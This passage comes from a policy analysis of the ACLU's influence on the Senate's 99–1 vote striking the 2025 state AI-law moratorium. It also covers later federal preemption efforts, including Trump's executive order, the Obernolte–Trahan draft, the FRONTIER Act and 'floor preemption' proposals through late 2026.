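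Some on the political right also disliked the link to broadband. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, warned that accepting even one dollar could endanger a state's whole grant. The International Center for Law & Economics published a statement from a supporter of pausing state AI laws. The statement, *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium*, called the condition "a bad precedent" even though it might be the least harmful option under the Senate's rules.

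### State laws and a federal floor

The ACLU's last argument was that the states' work on AI laws is, in Venzke's words, "an important foundation for eventual federal legislation." Zamore made the same point in his letter. In July, Venzke said the ACLU ultimately wanted a federal baseline of civil rights and civil liberties that states could add to, according to Broadband Breakfast's *ACLU Hosts Summit on Potential Pitfalls, Promises of AI* (2025). He wanted the same arrangement for privacy.

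Such a baseline is a federal floor, a national minimum that states may exceed. The moratorium would have limited the states without creating any minimum. The ACLU's letters do not describe what the floor should contain, but in May its allies at The Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology (2025) asked Congress to require fairness assessments for AI used in important decisions, notice to the people affected, ways to seek redress, privacy protections and independent audits.

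The ACLU's argument that state laws lead to federal ones is a prediction, and privacy is a discouraging precedent. The Brennan Center praised Illinois's 2008 biometric data law and California's 2018 consumer privacy law, but Congress still had no comprehensive privacy law in 2025. The argument is stronger as a case for letting states learn by doing. Venzke himself thought that Colorado's AI law "can be significantly improved," and a state will learn little about how to improve a law it cannot enforce for ten years.

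The defenders replied that this learning would be expensive. Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills, mostly in the states, in the first five months of 2025. They cited bills in New York and Illinois that would each have required AI developers to file special reports and undergo regular outside audits. A large company can absorb such costs more easily than a startup. Because AI services cross state lines, a demanding rule in one large state can affect products everywhere. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a one-page summary from Cruz's side, objected to a single state having the power "to set AI rules for the entire country."

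Some support for a pause came from outside the Republican Party. A spokesman for Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that Polis supported the moratorium, although it would have blocked Colorado's AI law.

Frazier and Thierer also answered the complaint that Congress was preempting state rules without replacing them. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating air fares and routes while the federal government was deregulating them. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which Thierer had taken as his model, blocked state taxes without creating a federal tax to replace them. These examples weaken the Brennan Center's claim that Congress had always supplied new federal rules. But both laws were much narrower than the moratorium. The 1998 law dealt only with taxes, while the moratorium would have covered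 everything from hiring software to political deepfakes.

Competition with China was the defenders' most urgent argument. Thierer warned against "shooting our own innovators in the foot at the starting line," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. The argument depends on state laws slowing AI developers enough to matter. The Brennan Center reviewed key state AI laws passed since 2019 and found that most regulate people who misuse AI, not how companies design it, so it concluded that suspending them would do little for developers. The review covered laws already passed, so it does not rule out heavier burdens from the bills that worried Frazier and Thierer. But most bills never become law. The Brennan Center counted nearly 100 AI bills passed by states in 2024.

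The argument about China is also mainly about companies that build advanced models, but the moratorium went well beyond them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, noted that both the House and Senate proposals would block state rules for the most advanced AI, like those proposed in New York's bill, but could also block rules for algorithmic technologies more generally (ARI, 2025). Blocking a rule on tenant-screening scores would do little to help the United States build better models than China.

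A federal floor would not have satisfied the moratorium's defenders, since states could still have added conflicting requirements on top of it. The ACLU was willing to accept those conflicts. Frazier and Thierer preferred to limit the states first and leave Congress free to act later, but H.R. 1 did not require Congress to pass any AI protections before the ten-year moratorium ended.

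## How much did the ACLU matter to the defeat, and has it kept to its position?

No public evidence shows that the ACLU changed any senator's vote on the moratorium. Opponents needed Republican votes, and Republican senators were hearing the same demand from their own governors, Republican state officials and conservative family groups. The ACLU has kept to its position, opposing both President Trump's executive order against state AI laws and a bipartisan House draft that would have suspended some of those laws for three years. It misdescribed the 2025 vote while doing so.

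### Who else opposed the moratorium

State officials wrote to Congress before the ACLU made its first formal request to the Senate on June 12, 2025. Forty state attorneys general urged Congress to drop the moratorium in May, and 260 state legislators did the same in early June. The legislators came from all 50 states and included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*.

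Seventeen Republican governors also wrote to the Senate, complaining that Congress was taking away the states' right to regulate AI "without a thoughtful public debate." *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a list put out by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, opens with that line, then quotes the attorneys general, the state legislators and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The order suggests which critics the Democrats expected Republican senators to listen to. The ACLU is not on the list, but that proves little, since Cantwell and Markey quoted it first in another release.

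On June 27, Encode, Fairplay, Common Sense Media and the Young People's Alliance led a letter from more than 100 groups, many of which work on children's online safety or against sexual exploitation. They warned that the moratorium would block state rules on sexualized AI companions and on the algorithms that determine what children see on social media. Conservative groups such as the Center for Arizona Policy and the Minnesota Family Council also signed, whereas the June 12 coalition letter had no obviously conservative signer. The ACLU did not sign the June 27 letter, though its allies the NAACP and Public Citizen did.

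Blackburn's office posted the letter on her Senate website. She already opposed the moratorium, so the letter did not create her view. But when she abandoned her deal with Cruz three days later, she cited harm to children, which was also the signers' main concern.

By then, the dispute was about whether the compromise protected the laws Blackburn cared about. Arnold and Bullock had argued the night before that it probably did not. On June 30, the AFL-CIO and a coalition of more than 130 groups working on children's safety, consumer protection and AI both attacked the new wording. The ACLU's two letters did not mention the new wording. If outside groups helped change Blackburn's mind that day, the ACLU was probably not the main one.

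The ACLU seems to have understood that Republicans would listen more to other opponents of the moratorium. The only opponents Venzke (2025) quoted in his June 30 letter were the governors, and he chose a passage about federalism, not discrimination: "Let states function as the laboratories of democracy they were intended to be." A Republican senator could safely ignore the ACLU, but would have found it harder to ignore a Republican governor at home. This was sensible lobbying, but it makes the ACLU's influence hard to detect, because a Republican who found the letter convincing may simply have been agreeing with the governors.

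### What the 99–1 vote measured

Senators were less united than the final tally suggests. Even with every Democrat voting to strike the moratorium, opponents needed four Republicans. Blackburn and Collins had sponsored the amendment, so opponents needed two more. It is unclear how many other Republicans would have joined them if the compromise had survived.

After Blackburn left the deal, Cruz withdrew it and then voted to strike his own provision. Other supporters had just as little reason to go on record for a measure that was about to lose. The vote shows that the moratorium had failed by the early morning of July 1, but not that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI or opposed every form of preemption.

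Later events support this reading. House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill in late 2025, months after the vote, but gave up in early December.

### The ACLU's claims of credit

The ACLU has claimed little credit for the result. In an account of the ACLU's July 2025 AI summit, its chief technology officer, Ijeoma Mbamalu, called the moratorium's removal lucky and credited it to "everyone who called on Congress." When the ACLU published its congressional scorecard in February 2026, it said its work had moved "key members on issues such as transgender rights and immigrants' rights." It listed the AI amendment among the votes it scored but did not say it had moved anyone on AI.

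The ACLU went further in an article the next day, which the ACLU of New Jersey posted on its website. It counted ten Republicans in Congress who had sided with the ACLU on 25 percent or more of their votes, and it called them "key to blocking efforts that threatened free speech and regulating artificial intelligence." The sentence is garbled, but the ACLU presumably meant that these Republicans helped to protect AI regulation, not block it.

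Even so, the claim doesn't fit the vote well. The article does not name the ten, and any who sit in the House had no separate floor vote on the moratorium. In the Senate, 52 of the 53 Republicans voted to strike it, so no particular group of ten decided the result. The 25 percent threshold is also low, since a senator who voted on all seven scored items could reach it with two votes on the ACLU's side, and nearly every Republican senator already had one from the AI vote. Some of the ten may therefore be in the group partly because of that vote.

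The ACLU also reported more than 3 million online actions and messages for 2025, but that total, like its count of calls to Congress, covers all of its issues.

Americans for Responsible Innovation made a more specific claim after the vote, saying it had helped organize the 260 state legislators and a coalition of over 130 advocacy groups, and gather more than 25,000 petitions against the moratorium. It had also held a press conference with Republican state lawmakers the Thursday before. None of this proves the group changed any votes, either, but all of it concerned the moratorium, and some of it was clearly aimed at Republicans.

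No senator or aide seems to have publicly named the ACLU as a reason for changing sides. There also seem to be no public records of a senator's position before and after a meeting with the ACLU, or of a change to the bill that only the ACLU had requested. Any of these would be better evidence of its influence. The closest public evidence is Cantwell and Markey's press release, which used Venzke's letter, but they already agreed with him. The timing of Blackburn's change of mind doesn't show the ACLU's influence either, because many groups were lobbying senators that day.

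The ACLU may still have helped to keep Democrats united. Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, supported the moratorium, yet no Democratic senator voted to keep it. A scored vote and a letter from 60 organizations would have made voting to keep it less attractive. But Democrats had plenty of other reasons to oppose a provision that Republicans had put into H.R. 1, so the ACLU's effect was probably small. Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget* credited a wide range of people, calling the result a victory for consumer advocates, civil rights groups, state lawmakers and parents.

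### The AI Action Plan and the executive order

At the July 2025 summit, Venzke suggested that people tell Congress "No AI moratoriums and no preemption of state laws." This was broader than the ACLU's June request, which concerned one provision of one bill.

Later that month, the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. In an ACLU statement responding to it, Venzke objected that the plan would have the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) review and potentially override state AI laws, and would cut off AI-related federal funding to states with strong protections. He called on the administration to rescind the measures.

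The ACLU said that the plan "thwarts the will of Congress," citing the 99–1 vote. But striking a provision from a bill leaves existing law unchanged and does not forbid the president to pursue the same goal by other means. Venzke's argument that the president was acting "beyond any statute passed by Congress" was better, because a president needs legal authority to override state law, however the Senate has voted.

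Trump went further on December 11, 2025, soon after the attempt to use the defense bill failed. Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, summarized the executive order section by section. Its main measures were:

- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **Federal money.** The Commerce Department was to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD funds, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
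- **Agency action.** The FCC's chair was to weigh a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was to target state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs."
- **Legislation.** Two presidential advisers were to draft a federal framework for Congress that would preempt state laws.

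The BEAD condition resembled the one senators struck in July, but it applied only to "non-deployment" funds, roughly what a state has left after paying to build its networks.

The ACLU called the order unconstitutional the same day. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) supports much of that charge, arguing that the Constitution gives the president no power to preempt state AI laws by executive order and that Congress has not delegated that power. But most of the order's sections instruct officials to sue, withhold money or consider new rules, and do not claim to cancel a state law directly. The government can bring even a weak lawsuit, and a court then decides whether the state law stands. The ACLU's objection is stronger against the funding conditions, because Congress controls federal spending and the Senate had just refused to attach such a condition to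 BEAD.

The order also told the advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or state procurement. It left room for other exceptions but did not name civil rights. Child safety had united conservative groups and Blackburn against the moratorium, so the administration may have learned from that defeat not to threaten child safety laws. If so, it had not drawn the same lesson about civil rights, the ACLU's main concern. A company could even use the language about "truthful outputs" to challenge a law on algorithmic discrimination, by arguing that the law forces it to change an accurate score.

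### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Guthrie had credited Obernolte with the original House text of the moratorium. ArcaMax reported that the draft was 269 pages long and that two more Republicans and two more Democrats backed its release.

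The draft was narrower than the moratorium, since it applied to state laws on the development of AI models, while the moratorium covered nearly every use of AI. The draft also came with federal rules, including cybersecurity standards and measures against catastrophic risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

The ACLU opposed the draft the same day. Jina John, its senior policy counsel for AI, privacy and technology, said the draft "fails to learn from Congress's previous attempts to block state AI regulations." The ACLU warned that the draft would largely prohibit states from regulating AI developers and could block privacy, antidiscrimination and safety requirements. The ACLU did not mention the three-year limit or the proposed federal rules.

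Those omissions made the draft look more like the moratorium than it was, but they do not make the ACLU inconsistent. The ACLU wants federal rules that states can exceed, and the draft would have barred states for three years from going further on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation had taken a softer line in 2025, when its president, Brad Carson, said there was "room for a debate" on preempting a targeted set of state laws if Congress passed a federal framework.

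The ACLU also misdescribed the 2025 vote in its release. It said the vote was 99 to 1 "against an amendment that would have created a 10-year moratorium," and that the 17 governors had opposed "that failed amendment." The moratorium was already in the bill, and senators voted for an amendment that removed it. The ACLU had described the vote correctly in July 2025 and again in its February 2026 scorecard, so this was probably a drafting mistake. The error matters somewhat because it makes the moratorium sound like a late proposal that never advanced, when the House had already passed it.

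The ACLU's claim that Congress has "twice overwhelmingly rejected" preemption is also too strong. The first rejection was the 99–1 vote, which took place only in the Senate. The ACLU did not identify the second, but it probably meant the defense bill. Republican leaders left preemption out of that bill without a floor vote on it. The ACLU could accurately have said that supporters of preemption had twice failed to get it through Congress.

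Other groups soon joined the opposition. On June 18, more than 130 organizations, including the Service Employees International Union and Common Cause, asked congressional leaders to reject the draft, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026).

The sponsors then narrowed the draft. They introduced the new version, H.R. 9925, on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had backed the draft, credited input from "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The ACLU can claim a share of that credit as one of many critics, but Peters did not single out any group.

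### Federal preemption in December 2026

Congress has still not passed a law that broadly preempts state AI laws. The main attempts of the past year came from the executive branch, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). After the executive order, the White House published a framework in March that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict. EPIC, which had signed the June 2025 coalition letter with the ACLU, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

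The moratorium's defeat left Colorado free to enforce its AI act or weaken it. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the act, but before any court could settle the matter, Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 based mainly on notice. EPIC said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but Polis had wanted a pause on state AI laws since 2025, and even Venzke had thought the old act needed improvement.

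The July version of the FRONTIER Act would restrict state laws less than the June draft. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep their generally applicable laws, their protections for minors and their rules for businesses that use AI. That last exception matters most to the ACLU, since employers, lenders and landlords usually make the decisions it worries about. A state might have more trouble requiring the company that builds a hiring tool to pay for an independent bias audit, though that could depend on how broadly courts read "developer."

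On November 19, Trahan proposed a revision with what she called "floor preemption," under which the federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Two other major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, would also preserve stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable."

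The ACLU does not seem to have published a position on either version of the FRONTIER Act. Its most recent statement on AI legislation appears to be from September 15, when the ACLU (2026) opposed section 509 of the Clarity Act, a cryptocurrency bill. That section would let companies seek waivers from financial regulators' rules for "AI test projects." John said companies should not be free to use Americans as "guinea pigs" in experiments that violate existing laws. The provision concerns federal rather than state rules, but the ACLU made a familiar objection, that companies could test AI in lending or housing without considering whether it discriminates.

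Trahan's revision is close to what Venzke said he wanted in July 2025, a federal baseline that states could add to. It does not literally satisfy his slogan of "no preemption of state laws", because it would preempt weaker ones. The ACLU would probably not mind a stronger federal law replacing a weak state law. It would have more reason to worry about who decides which is stronger. For example, a state might require developers to report serious incidents sooner than federal law does, but cover fewer kinds of incident. A developer could argue that the state law was less protective overall, and a court might agree.

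A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had asked the Senate for a similar arrangement on September 16. The signers, including Public Citizen and Consumer Reports, wanted binding federal safety standards and said Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards." Their letter, like the three current bills, was about the dangers of advanced AI. None of those bills is mainly about discrimination in hiring, credit or housing, so passing one would not by itself create the civil rights baseline the ACLU has asked for.

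*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress in January. That makes another moratorium like the one in H.R. 1 unlikely to pass soon. Any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again in the new Congress, and Trump, who wants to preempt state laws, could veto a bill that protects them.
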